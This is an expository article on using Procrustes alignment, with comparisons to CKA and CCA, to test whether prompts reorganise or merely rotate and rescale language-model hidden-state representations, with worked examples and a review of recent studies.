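# Procrustes analysis of model representations under different prompts: what changes in distance do and do not show

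## Comparing the same concepts under two prompts

Procrustes analysis is a statistical method for comparing two sets of matched points. It slides, turns and (in most versions) resizes one set to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains. Researchers who study large language models use it to compare the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that a model computes for the same concepts under two prompts. They usually take a small remaining distance to mean that the concepts kept their arrangement when the prompt changed, and a large one to mean that they did not. The reliability of this interpretation depends partly on where the vectors come from and what the distance between two of them represents.

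### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It first looks up a stored vector for each token. At this stage, which researchers call layer 0, the word "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans.

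The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step computes, for each token, a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it, and adds the result to the token's vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately and adds its own output. A token's vector after a block is called its hidden state at that layer, or its representation or embedding. The model computes its scores for the next token from the last token's hidden state at the last layer.

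*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) lists eight open models with 28 to 42 layers and hidden states of 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. Meta's mid-sized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. The paper's analysis excludes layer 0 because its vectors carry no context yet and mostly reflect the word itself.

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) uses the notation $h_{m,\ell}(x,t)$ to identify a hidden state by four indices, which are the model $m$, layer $\ell$, prompt $x$ and token position $t$. To compare two prompts, a researcher holds the model and layer fixed, changes $x$, and picks $t by some rule. The model's weights also stay fixed. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) argue that if a model can do a new task with the same weights, the prompt's contribution must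 occur in the representations.

In models that generate text from left to right, a word can't attend to text that comes after it, so an instruction can change a word's hidden states only if it comes before the word.

### One vector per concept

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, supply an example that serves for the whole subject. Their material includes 1,920 short stories: eight emotions crossed with eight topics, and 30 stories for each combination. One is a joyful story about a performance review at work, another a sad story about a thesis defence. Each story goes through the model once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" The two questions are the two conditions, and the stories are the items. (Other studies use single words or numbers as items; nothing in the method changes.)

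For each run, Cheng and Kriegeskorte keep the hidden state at the last input token in every layer. The model computes the first word of its answer from this position. For OPT-2.7B, an older model in their set, the input always ends with "Answer:", so the last token is the same for every story under both questions. Any difference between the stories' vectors at that position therefore comes through attention.

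Stacking the vectors gives two tables, $X^A$ for the topic question and $X^B$ for the emotion question. Each has $n$ rows, one per story, and $d$ columns, here 1,920 by 4,096 for a model the size of Llama 3 8B. Row $i$ represents the same story in both tables, and everything that follows relies on this pairing.

The last token is only one possible choice of $t$. When the items are single words, the obvious choice is the word's own token. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words through templates such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of w." and "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by w.", which are close to word-level versions of the topic and emotion questions. They take the hidden state at the word, averaging over its tokens if the model splits it into several. Their paper *The Representational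 Geometry of Number* (2026) uses the same rule for the numbers 1 to 9, so $n$ is only 9. The vector for 3, for example, comes from the digit in sentences like "I have a total of 3 apples."

The other common choice is averaging, which can mean two different procedures. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, average over all the tokens of a sentence, excluding the instruction before it. Schiekiera and colleagues, in one of their four set-ups, average the vectors of one word over 50 sentences from the web. This second procedure gives a general-purpose vector for the word but blurs the effect of any particular context, which is what a comparison of prompts is meant to measure.

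Whether an instruction appears to change a model's representations can depend on whether the researcher compares sentence averages or last-token vectors. Kirsanov and colleagues computed both for the same sentences and measured how easily flat boundaries could separate five categories of sentiment. An instruction to classify the sentences by sentiment had little effect on the averages, but it made the categories clearly easier to separate in the last-token vectors, from around layer 8 to the end of the network.

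### Distances as a picture of structure

Two measures of closeness dominate this literature. The Euclidean distance between vectors $a$ and $b$ is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to $d$ dimensions:

$$\text{dist}(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d} (a_k - b_k)^2}$$

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) are 2 apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine similarity is 1. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so its value depends on where the origin is. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore subtract the average vector before computing it.

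Computing a distance for every pair of items gives an $n \times n$ distance matrix, which neuroscientists call a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. For the 1,920 stories, it covers 1,842,240 different pairs. The matrix does not record the original axes, so a researcher can compare two distance matrices entry by entry even when their underlying vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

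Reading such a table as a picture of concepts predates language models. Psychologists have used people's judgements to treat similarity as distance in a mental space since the early 1960s. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe the version used in neuroscience. Each neuron in a brain region supplies one dimension, each object a person sees becomes a point, and the geometry of the points defines the nature of the representation. They argue for studying the whole geometry, and not just which categories a decoder can tell apart, because a decoder can succeed on very different arrangements. A straight boundary could separate two categories that form two tight clusters, two parallel lines or the two halves of a single blob. These arrangements differ a good deal in which items lie close together, and this matters because a later stage of processing can easily group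 nearby items and treat them alike, which gives a basis for generalisation.

For a language model, the dimensions of the hidden state take the place of the neurons, and "conceptual structure" means the pattern of distances. If each question produces a structure that fits its task, career stories should lie near each other under the topic question, whatever their mood, and joyful stories should lie near each other under the emotion question, whatever their topic.

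There is some evidence for this assumption about what distances mean. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of concepts (such as "Earth's natural satellite") after a series of worked examples, and took the resulting vectors. With 72 examples, similarities between the vectors correlated at 0.776 with human ratings of how similar pairs of concepts are. FastText, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector, reached 0.464. In a test of picking the odd one out of three objects, the Llama vectors matched the human choice 52% of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

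Schiekiera and colleagues compared hidden states with the choices that the same model makes. Over a vocabulary of 5,000 nouns, each model picked the two words out of 16 that were most related to a cue, and the researchers built a similarity matrix from the picks. This matrix had an average correlation of 0.43 with the matrix from the model's hidden states. The correlation was only 0.18 for free association, in which the model named five words that came to mind. A model's hidden-state matrix correlated much more strongly with the hidden states of other models, at 0.74. The depth of best agreement depended on how the researchers extracted the vectors. It was about 30% of the way through the network for vectors from a single fixed prompt and about 72% for averages over 50 sentences.

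Distances between hidden states correlate moderately with how a model relates concepts, and the strength of the correlation varies with the test. As Schiekiera and colleagues point out, this correlation does not establish that any feature of the hidden states caused the choices.

### Movement without restructuring

Given the two tables, the most direct comparison is to add up how far each story's vector moved:

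$$\lVert X^B - X^A \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i^B - x_i^A \rVert^2$$

Cheng and Kriegeskorte divide this quantity by the summed squared length of the vectors in $X^A$, so a value of 1 means the movement is as large as the vectors themselves. Across their models and datasets, the ratio is between about 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and rises almost steadily to between 0.1 and 1 at the top of the network.

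That does not necessarily mean the structure has changed drastically. For example, three stories might have these positions in two dimensions under the topic question: a joyful career story at (0, 0), a sad career story at (3, 0) and a joyful travel story at (0, 4). The table below shows four possible results under the emotion question.

| Change under the emotion question | Distance between the two career stories | Distance between the two joyful stories | Distance between the other two stories | Summed squared movement |
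|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (topic question) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Every story shifts by (10, 0) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 300 |
| Half turn around the origin | 3 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| All coordinates double | 6 | 8 | 10 | 25 |
| Sad career story moves to (4, 0), joyful travel story to (0, 3) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The shift and the half turn produce the most movement and leave every distance alone. Doubling multiplies all distances by one common factor, which is what rescaling means here. Only the last row changes the ratios between distances, so only the last row is a reorganisation: the joyful career story used to be closest to the other career story and is now closest to the other joyful one. It also has by far the smallest total movement. (The three points still form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. What changed is which story sits at which corner, and a comparison that ignored the pairing of rows would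 miss it.)

Real hidden states show a good deal of harmless movement. In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's data, a single shift common to all items, which leaves the distances between them unchanged, accounts for the largest share of the change they can explain. The raw total change also depends on things that have little to do with topic or emotion, and it was largest when the starting prompt was an irrelevant question such as "What is the capital of France?"

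In their study of the 1,000 words, Hu and colleagues subtract each word's vector under a neutral template from its vector under another template, then compare the direction of that difference with the average direction across words. The typical angle between the two is 38 to 50 degrees, depending on the model and layer. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions would be near 90 degrees apart, so each word moves partly in a shared direction and partly in its own.

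Those individual movements do not prove that the structure changed. When all coordinates double in the example above, one story stays put, one moves 3 to the right and one moves 4 upwards, but the ratios between distances stay the same.

A prompt can affect a model even when the distance matrix stays the same. Cheng and Kriegeskorte took the common shift from one prompt to another, added it to a model's hidden states at a single layer for new items, and let the model continue from there. Adding the same shift to every item does not change the Euclidean distances between them, but the model's answers moved towards those it gives under the other prompt.

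Comparing representations across prompts raises two questions. The first is whether the prompt rescaled the structure or reorganised it. Procrustes alignment addresses this by removing the best-fitting shift, rotation and uniform scale factor, then measuring the remaining difference. The second is whether the change matters, which depends on whether it is larger than rewording the prompt would produce and whether it affects the model's behaviour.

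Hu and colleagues argue from the numbers 1 to 9 that prompts move concepts but keep the relations between them. Cheng and Kriegeskorte instead see prompts as reorganising concepts, since they find that the distances between items change to suit the question and that no shift, rotation or uniform scaling can reproduce the change. A third view is that geometry alone does not show what a model computes, and results from Kirsanov and colleagues support it. With five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples they used, while the categories were almost equally separable in the best and worst runs.

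## How Procrustes alignment is calculated

Procrustes alignment finds the shift, rotation and (optionally) scale factor that minimise the summed squared distance between matching rows of the two tables. A formula gives the exact answer, so the result doesn't depend on a starting guess.

Procrustes analysis is named after an innkeeper in a Greek tale who stretched his guests or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed (Gower, 1975, *Generalized Procrustes Analysis*).

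### Finding the best shift and rotation

Whatever the rotation, the squared distances are smallest when the shift gives the two sets of points the same average position. The calculation therefore starts by centring each table, which means subtracting its mean row ($\mu_A$ or $\mu_B$) from all of its rows. Below, superscripts mark the raw tables, $X^A$ and $X^B$, and subscripts mark the centred ones, $X_A$ and $X_B$.

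The next step is to choose an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which is a $d \times d$ matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$. Multiplying every row of a table by $Q$ turns the whole set of points around the origin, possibly with a mirror reflection, and preserves every distance between them. The best $Q$ minimises

$$\lVert X_A Q - X_B \rVert^2 = \lVert X_A \rVert^2 + \lVert X_B \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top X_A^\top X_B)$$

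Here $\lVert X \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries in a table, and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Rotation doesn't change the first two terms on the right, so the best $Q$ maximizes the trace.

The matrix $X_A^\top X_B$ records how each dimension under one prompt varies with each dimension under the other, across the items. Its singular value decomposition is

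$$X_A^\top X_B = U \Sigma V^\top$$

where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal, with entries $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_d \geq 0$. These entries are the singular values. Each one measures how strongly the items' positions along a direction under prompt A (a column of $U$) go together with their positions along a partner direction under prompt B (the matching column of $V$).

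Substituting the decomposition into the trace gives $\sum_k \sigma_k z_{kk}$, where $Z = V^\top Q^\top U$. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1. The trace therefore can't exceed the sum of the singular values, which this section writes as $N$. It reaches $N$ when $Z$ is the identity matrix, and that happens when

$$Q = UV^\top$$

This matrix turns each direction in $U$ onto its partner in $V$. The smallest possible residual is then

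$$R = \lVert X_A \rVert^2 + \lVert X_B \rVert^2 - 2N$$

This solution is usually credited to Schönemann (1966), in *A generalized solution of the orthogonal procrustes problem*, although the psychologist Ten Berge also lists Green (1952), Kristof (1964), Fischer and Roppert (1965) and Cliff (1966). Unlike Green's version, Schönemann's also works when some columns of a table are linear combinations of others. This is usually the case with hidden states, because a study with fewer items than dimensions can't have linearly independent columns.

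The matrix $UV^\top$ may include a reflection. Gower describes a correction that gives a pure rotation by reversing the direction with the smallest singular value, $\sigma$. This adds $4\sigma$ to the residual. When there are more dimensions than items, at least one singular value is 0, so some pure rotation always fits as well as $UV^\top$.

### Adding a scale factor

Suppose the fit may also multiply $X_A$ by a positive number $c$. The best rotation stays the same, and the quantity to minimise becomes $c^2\lVert X_A \rVert^2 + \lVert X_B \rVert^2 - 2cN$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

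$$c = \frac{N}{\lVert X_A \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{residual} = \lVert X_B \rVert^2 (1 - s^2), \qquad s = \frac{N}{\lVert X_A \rVert \, \lVert X_B \rVert}$$

The number $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures similarity of shape. The Procrustes disparity is

$$M^2 = 1 - s^2$$

The disparity is the share of $\lVert X_B \rVert^2$ that the best shift, rotation and scale factor leave unexplained. Dividing each centred table by its norm before fitting the scale, so that $\lVert X_A \rVert = \lVert X_B \rVert = 1$, gives the same number. The disparity is 0 when the two sets have the same shape and 1 only if no dimension under one prompt varies with any dimension under the other.

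Crosilla's review, *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, credits Schönemann and Carroll (1970) with adding the scale factor. Gower points out that the factor for fitting A to B is generally not the inverse of the factor for fitting B to A. Their product is $s^2$, so they are inverses only when the fit is perfect, and $c$ understates the ratio of sizes whenever the shapes differ. Swapping the tables changes neither $s$ nor $M^2$.

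Researchers report several functions of $s$, sometimes under the same name. Some report the residual, which equals $2(1-s)$ and can be as large as 2 if both tables have unit size and the fit includes no further scaling. Others report the angle whose cosine is $s$.

| Shape similarity $s$ | Unit-size residual $2(1-s)$ | Disparity $M^2$ | Angle $\arccos s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 8.1° |
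| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 25.8° |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 60° |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 90° |

For nearly identical shapes, the unit-size residual and the disparity are almost equal, but they differ more as the match gets worse. A "Procrustes distance" of 0.75 means $s = 0.625$ if it is the unit-size residual and $s = 0.5$ if it is the disparity.

### Splitting the movement into four parts

The same quantities account for all the movement between the raw tables. Since the centred columns sum to zero, the movement of the average separates cleanly from the rest:

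$$\lVert X^B - X^A \rVert^2 = n\lVert \mu_B - \mu_A \rVert^2 + \lVert X_B - X_A \rVert^2$$

The last term equals $\lVert X_A \rVert^2 + \lVert X_B \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(X_A^\top X_B)$. Adding and subtracting both $2N$ and $2\lVert X_A \rVert \lVert X_B \rVert$, then regrouping, gives an exact split:

$$\lVert X^B - X^A \rVert^2 = \underbrace{n\lVert \mu_B - \mu_A \rVert^2}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{2\left(N - \mathrm{tr}\,X_A^\top X_B\right)}_{\text{rotation}} + \underbrace{\left(\lVert X_B \rVert - \lVert X_A \rVert\right)^2}_{\text{size}} + \underbrace{2\left(\lVert X_A \rVert \lVert X_B \rVert - N\right)}_{\text{shape}}$$

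No part can be negative. The rotation part compares the best $Q$ with no rotation, and the best $Q$ always fits at least as well. The shape part can't be negative because $N$ is the inner product of a rotated $X_A$ and $X_B$, and the inner product of two tables never exceeds the product of their sizes.

Suppose a model represents four concepts in two dimensions: joyful career at (2, 1), sad career at (2, −1), joyful travel at (−2, 1) and sad travel at (−2, −1). The horizontal axis separates the topics and the vertical axis separates the moods. A second prompt rotates the arrangement 90° anticlockwise, scales it by a factor of 2 and then shifts it by (3, 0).

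| Concept | First prompt | Second prompt | Squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful career | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | 10 |
| Sad career | (2, −1) | (5, 4) | 34 |
| Joyful travel | (−2, 1) | (1, −4) | 34 |
| Sad travel | (−2, −1) | (5, −4) | 58 |

The total is 136. The first table already has its average at the origin, and centring the second removes the (3, 0). The sizes are then $\lVert X_A \rVert^2 = 20$ and $\lVert X_B \rVert^2 = 80$, and

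$$X_A^\top X_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 32 \\ -8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 32 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This $Q$ sends (2, 1) to (−1, 2), which is the quarter turn. The singular values sum to $N = 40$, the trace is 0, and $\lVert X_A \rVert \lVert X_B \rVert = \sqrt{20 \times 80} = 40$. The four parts are:

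- shift: $4 \times 3^2 = 36$
- rotation: $2(40 - 0) = 80$
- size: $80 + 20 - 2 \times 40 = 20$
- shape: $2(40 - 40) = 0$

They add up to 136. The fitted scale is $40/20 = 2$, $s$ is 1 and the disparity is 0. All four concepts moved, but the ratios of the distances between them did not change.

The split also applies to the earlier example of three stories at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4).

| Change | Shift | Rotation | Size | Shape | Total |
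|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every story shifts by (10, 0) | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Half turn around the origin | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All coordinates double | 8.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 25 |
| Stories move to (4, 0) and (0, 3) | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.99 | 2 |

The half turn and the doubling both have a shift part because turning or stretching around the origin, which isn't the triangle's centre, also moves the average. Only the reorganisation has a shape part. Its disparity is just 0.059, even though the joyful career story now has a different nearest neighbour.

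The shape part equals $2\lVert X_A \rVert \lVert X_B \rVert (1 - s)$, so it grows with the size of the representations. If the vectors in one layer are ten times as long as those in another, the same $s$ gives a shape part a hundred times as large. Comparisons between layers or models therefore need $s$, $M^2$ or the angle.

Gower presents a related breakdown as an analysis of variance. His table separates the translation from the rest, then divides the rest into what the aligned sets share and how they differ. He also breaks the difference down by item.

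### Distances between more than two prompts

Researchers comparing representations under three or more prompts may want a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Such a distance is a metric if it is also the same in both directions and is zero only between equivalent representations.

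Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, define a family of metrics. A researcher chooses a way of preparing the tables and a set of allowed transformations, then measures the distance left after the best allowed transformation. The result is a metric if the transformations preserve distances and form a group, meaning that combining or undoing them gives another allowed transformation. Allowing only a reordering of the dimensions gives a strict comparison, neuron by neuron. Centring the tables and allowing any orthogonal $Q$ gives two Procrustes metrics:

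$$\sqrt{R} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta = \arccos s$$

The size-and-shape distance includes differences in size. The angular distance treats each centred table as a single vector of $n \times d$ numbers and takes the angle between the two vectors after the best rotation, so overall size has no effect.

Gower gave a short proof of the triangle inequality for $\sqrt{R}$. It starts by rotating two tables to fit a third as well as possible. Each table can be treated as a point in $n \times d$ dimensions, so by the ordinary triangle inequality, the distance between the first two is at most the sum of their distances from the third. Rotating the first to best fit the second cannot move them farther apart, so the bound still holds.

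The disparity, $M^2 = \sin^2\theta$, is not a metric because it can break the triangle inequality. If three prompts lie in a line with 10° between neighbours, each neighbouring pair has a disparity of 0.03, but the first and last have 0.117, nearly twice the sum. The simpler score $1 - s$ can also break the inequality. When Williams and colleagues used it to compare brain regions in mice, 17 of 1,128 pairs broke the inequality with at least one other region. About 10% of pairs of image-recognition networks did too. These violations affect analyses that group prompts by distance, but not judgements of whether a single pair has the same shape.

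Gower's generalised version aligns many tables at once. It rotates each one towards their average, recomputes the average, and repeats until the residual stops falling.

### The link to distance matrices

Alignment works on coordinates, and a distance matrix contains none. Even so, the residual is a function of distances alone. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) prove this in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, using the tables of inner products between items:

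$$K_A = X_A X_A^\top, \qquad K_B = X_B X_B^\top$$

The sizes follow directly, because $\lVert X_A \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\,K_A$. The sum $N$ takes one more step. Squaring the singular values of $X_A^\top X_B$ gives the eigenvalues of $X_A^\top X_B X_B^\top X_A$, which is $X_A^\top K_B X_A$. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other doesn't alter the non-zero eigenvalues, so they are also the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of $K_B K_A$. Hence

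$$R = \mathrm{tr}\,K_A + \mathrm{tr}\,K_B - 2\sum_k \sqrt{\lambda_k(K_B K_A)}$$

and the original coordinates have dropped out.

An inner-product matrix and a Euclidean distance matrix contain the same information. The squared distance between items $i$ and $j$ is $K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$. Subtracting the row and column means from the squared distances, adding the overall mean and multiplying by −½ recovers $K$. The residual $R$ is therefore zero if and only if the two distance matrices are identical, and $M^2$ is zero if and only if one is a multiple of the other.

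A Procrustes score and a correlation between distance matrices therefore draw on the same information. When they disagree, it is because they give different weights to the same differences.

Small changes in the inner products also guarantee a good alignment. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, prove that

$$\sqrt{R} \leq (2d)^{1/4} \sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{where } \varepsilon = \lVert K_A - K_B \rVert$$

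Equivalently, if the root-mean-square difference between the inner products is $\delta$, the average squared distance between aligned items is at most $\sqrt{2d}\,\delta$. The theorem also holds for uncentred tables.

No smaller bound would hold for every pair of tables. In the paper's example, two items lie on a line, both at position $a$ in one table and at $a$ and $-a$ in the other. The only orthogonal transformations of a line are the identity and reflection through the origin. Either one leaves one item $2a$ from its position in the other table, which equals the bound.

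For language models, the guarantee is weak. With 4,096 dimensions, $\sqrt{2d}$ is about 90, so guaranteeing an average squared distance of 0.1 requires inner products that agree to within about 0.001. The bound is tighter when there are few items, because $d$ can be the number of dimensions they span. For nine centred items, $d$ is at most 8, so the factor is at most 4. Maystre and colleagues compared all 21 pairings of seven text-embedding models and found residuals well below this worst-case bound.

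### What the rotation matrix leaves undetermined

The residual has a single value, but often many different matrices $Q$ achieve it. Return to the four concepts and suppose that the second prompt only makes joyful travel and sad travel trade places. The squared movement is 8, all of it in the shape part, and

$$X_A^\top X_B = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second singular value is 0 because the vertical positions under the two prompts are uncorrelated. One optimal $Q$ leaves everything in place, and another flips the vertical axis. Both give a residual of 8, so the data provide no reason to prefer either.

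With hidden states, this ambiguity affects most of the dimensions. Nine centred items, such as the numbers 1 to 9 in Hu and colleagues' study, span at most 8 of 4,096 dimensions, so the matrix $X_A^\top X_B$ has at least 4,088 singular values equal to 0. Maystre and colleagues note in one of their proofs that $UV^\top$ is not unique in such cases. The software must fill in the remaining columns of $U$ and $V$, and any perpendicular set gives the same fit. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.39 million adjustable angles, and at least 8.35 million of them have no effect on the fit.

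A claim such as "the emotion prompt rotates the space by 70 degrees" therefore needs care, because angles from the full matrix $Q$ mostly reflect how the software completed the decomposition. The rotation part of the four-part split avoids this problem, because $N$ and the trace are the same for every optimal $Q$. It also helps to restrict both tables to the directions their items span before computing angles, though the smallest singular values may still make some angles unstable.

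The ambiguity matters more when researchers apply a fitted $Q$ to new items. In *Rotate2Think*, Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2026) fit a rotation from a model's average hidden state over a question to its average hidden state over the reasoning that follows. They fit it on up to 30 problems from each of several datasets, then apply it to unseen questions. If a new question's hidden state has a component outside the span of the fitted examples, those examples do not determine the direction in which the rotation sends that component.

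The predicted vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.96 with the real ones. But most of that match could come from the average reasoning vector, which the method adds back after rotating, because the vectors in each set had an average cosine similarity of about 0.93 with their own mean. The method improved accuracy in 30 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. This supports its usefulness but does not establish that the full rotation is meaningful.

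More items reduce the ambiguity. In Maystre and colleagues' search experiments, which used embeddings of 312 to 1,024 dimensions, the benefit of alignment levelled off at about 10,000 paired texts.

### CKA and canonical correlation analysis

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are common alternatives for comparing representations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, popularised the linear form of CKA:

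$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X_A^\top X_B \rVert^2}{\lVert X_A^\top X_A \rVert \, \lVert X_B^\top X_B \rVert}$$

Like $s$, CKA stays the same under any shift, rotation, reflection or uniform scaling. Its numerator sums the squared singular values, whereas $s$ uses the singular values themselves, so large shared directions count for more in CKA.

CCA finds the combination of dimensions in each table that correlates best with a combination in the other, then the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each pair gets a correlation between 0 and 1, regardless of how much the items vary along those combinations. The average of these correlations, a common summary, stays the same even when dimensions are stretched unequally and mixed, as long as the change is reversible.

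| Measure | Shift | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Unequal stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw squared change | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Residual $R$ | No effect | No effect | Counts | Counts |
| $s$, $M^2$ or $\arccos s$ | No effect | No effect | No effect | Counts |
| CKA | No effect | No effect | No effect | Counts |
| CCA | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

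The example in which the two travel concepts trade places shows how differently the measures weight the axes. The trade fully preserves the difference between topics and entirely removes the difference between moods. The concepts' variance along the topic axis is four times their variance along the mood axis. Procrustes weights the two axes 4 to 1, which gives $s = 16/20 = 0.8$. CCA weights them equally and gives an average of 0.5. CKA squares the weights to 16 to 1 and gives 0.94, so a researcher who saw only the CKA score could easily conclude that almost nothing had changed.

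Harvey and colleagues found in numerical tests on random matrices that CKA and $s$ can differ by a factor of two or three. They concluded that the measures are not interchangeable.

CKA can be interpreted in practice as a measure of what simple linear decoders can extract from both representations. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, consider decoders that predict a target value for each item from its vector, with a penalty on large weights. The normalised agreement between the decoders' outputs for the two tables, averaged over random targets, equals CKA. The paper also shows that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar outputs. The converse holds only when the representations have few effective dimensions, meaning that most of their variance lies along a few directions.

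Researchers disagree about whether unequal stretching should count as a change. One argument for CCA is that the next layer could undo any reversible linear transformation by adjusting its weights, so the transformation need not affect what the network computes. Kornblith and colleagues reply that the relative size of directions carries information. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large directions, and distances between items depend mainly on those. When only the prompt changes, the weights stay fixed, so the next layer cannot adjust them to undo a transformation.

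Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unaffected by every reversible linear transformation can't distinguish between representations when there are at least as many dimensions as items. With 1,920 stories in 4,096 dimensions, some linear transformation will normally map the first table exactly onto the second, whatever effect the prompts had. CCA would therefore give a perfect score, even if the stories in the two tables were paired at random.

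Williams and colleagues use a parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, to connect CCA to Procrustes. At $\alpha = 0$, the method equalises the variance in all directions before rotating, which amounts to CCA. At $\alpha = 1$, it skips the equalising and gives the ordinary Procrustes angle. Intermediate values partially equalise the variance, so the score depends on $\alpha$ as well as on the data.

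## The view that prompts move concepts but keep their relations

Hu and colleagues argue in their number study that a language model keeps the relations between concepts from one task to another, while each concept's coordinates change. On this view, a researcher should expect a small residual after alignment, even when the raw vectors have moved far.

The argument for this view starts from two competing requirements. A model has to use what it has learned about a concept in many tasks. Counting, comparing and adding all use the fact that 3 lies between 2 and 4, for example, which favours one shared arrangement of the numbers. But if every task used the same directions in the space, a later layer that responded to those directions could pick up information meant for another task, which favours separate directions for each task. A rotation meets both requirements because it moves the whole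 arrangement into new directions without changing any of the distances within it.

Xu and colleagues connect a similar idea to conceptual role semantics, the philosophical theory that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking. If the theory is right and distances capture those relations, a prompt that moves every concept but preserves the distances between them does not change their meanings.

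### Nine numbers across tasks

The number study, from February 2026, covers eleven tasks, including variants. Hu and colleagues wrote five sentences for each task and presented the numbers both as digits and as English words.

| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Size of a set | "I have a total of 3 apples." |
| Comparison | Greater, smaller | "A number bigger than two is three." |
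| Arithmetic | Addition and multiplication, with the number as an operand or as the result | "Zero added to three gives three." |
| Order | Successor, predecessor | "The number after two is three." |
| Properties | Parity (odd or even), primality | "The set of odd numbers includes three." |

They ran the sentences through four models: BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 further trained on mathematics. BERT uses the text on both sides of a word, while the others use only the text before it. The researchers took each number's vector three-quarters of the way through the network, scaled it to length 1 and, for most analyses, averaged the vectors for each number.

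Hu and colleagues first looked for three patterns found in experiments on people, who take longer to compare two numbers that are close together, are both large, or have a ratio near 1. These patterns suggest a mental number line on which large numbers sit closer together than small ones. Using cosine similarity in place of reaction time, Hu and colleagues found that distance and ratio predicted similarity almost perfectly in every task they tested. They excluded parity and primality from this analysis because those tasks had distinct structures.

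The effect of size was less consistent. In Qwen2.5-Math, it appeared in the "greater than" and successor tasks but not in the "smaller than" and predecessor tasks. The order of the numbers was therefore more consistent across tasks than their spacing.

Procrustes alignment gave an average disparity of about 0.010 between tasks. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the identities of the numbers, so that the 3 in one task might be paired with the 7 in another, the disparity rose to between 0.077 and 0.273. The close match therefore depends on pairing each number with itself. This is the study's most direct evidence that the relations between numbers stay the same across tasks.

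However, the shuffled scores are lower than a simple number line would produce. Nine evenly spaced points on a straight line would average 0.875 after shuffling. Nine points all equally far apart would score 0 under any shuffle, because swapping two of them changes no distances. The reported scores suggest that the numbers are closer to equally far apart, and that a number line accounts for only part of the differences between them.

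A task could change the spacing of the number line considerably and still produce a disparity as small as the 0.010 that Hu and colleagues report. Suppose the line holds 30% of the variance and the rest spreads evenly over the other seven directions that nine centred points can span. Shuffling then gives an average disparity of about 0.09, which is within the reported range. Changing the line from even to logarithmic spacing, with everything else fixed, gives only about 0.009.

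This calculation assumes that each table was divided by its size, as the usual definition of disparity requires, but the formula in the paper doesn't include that step. If the figures are raw residuals, they also depend on how spread out the numbers in the tables were, and only the contrast with the shuffled scores is easy to interpret.

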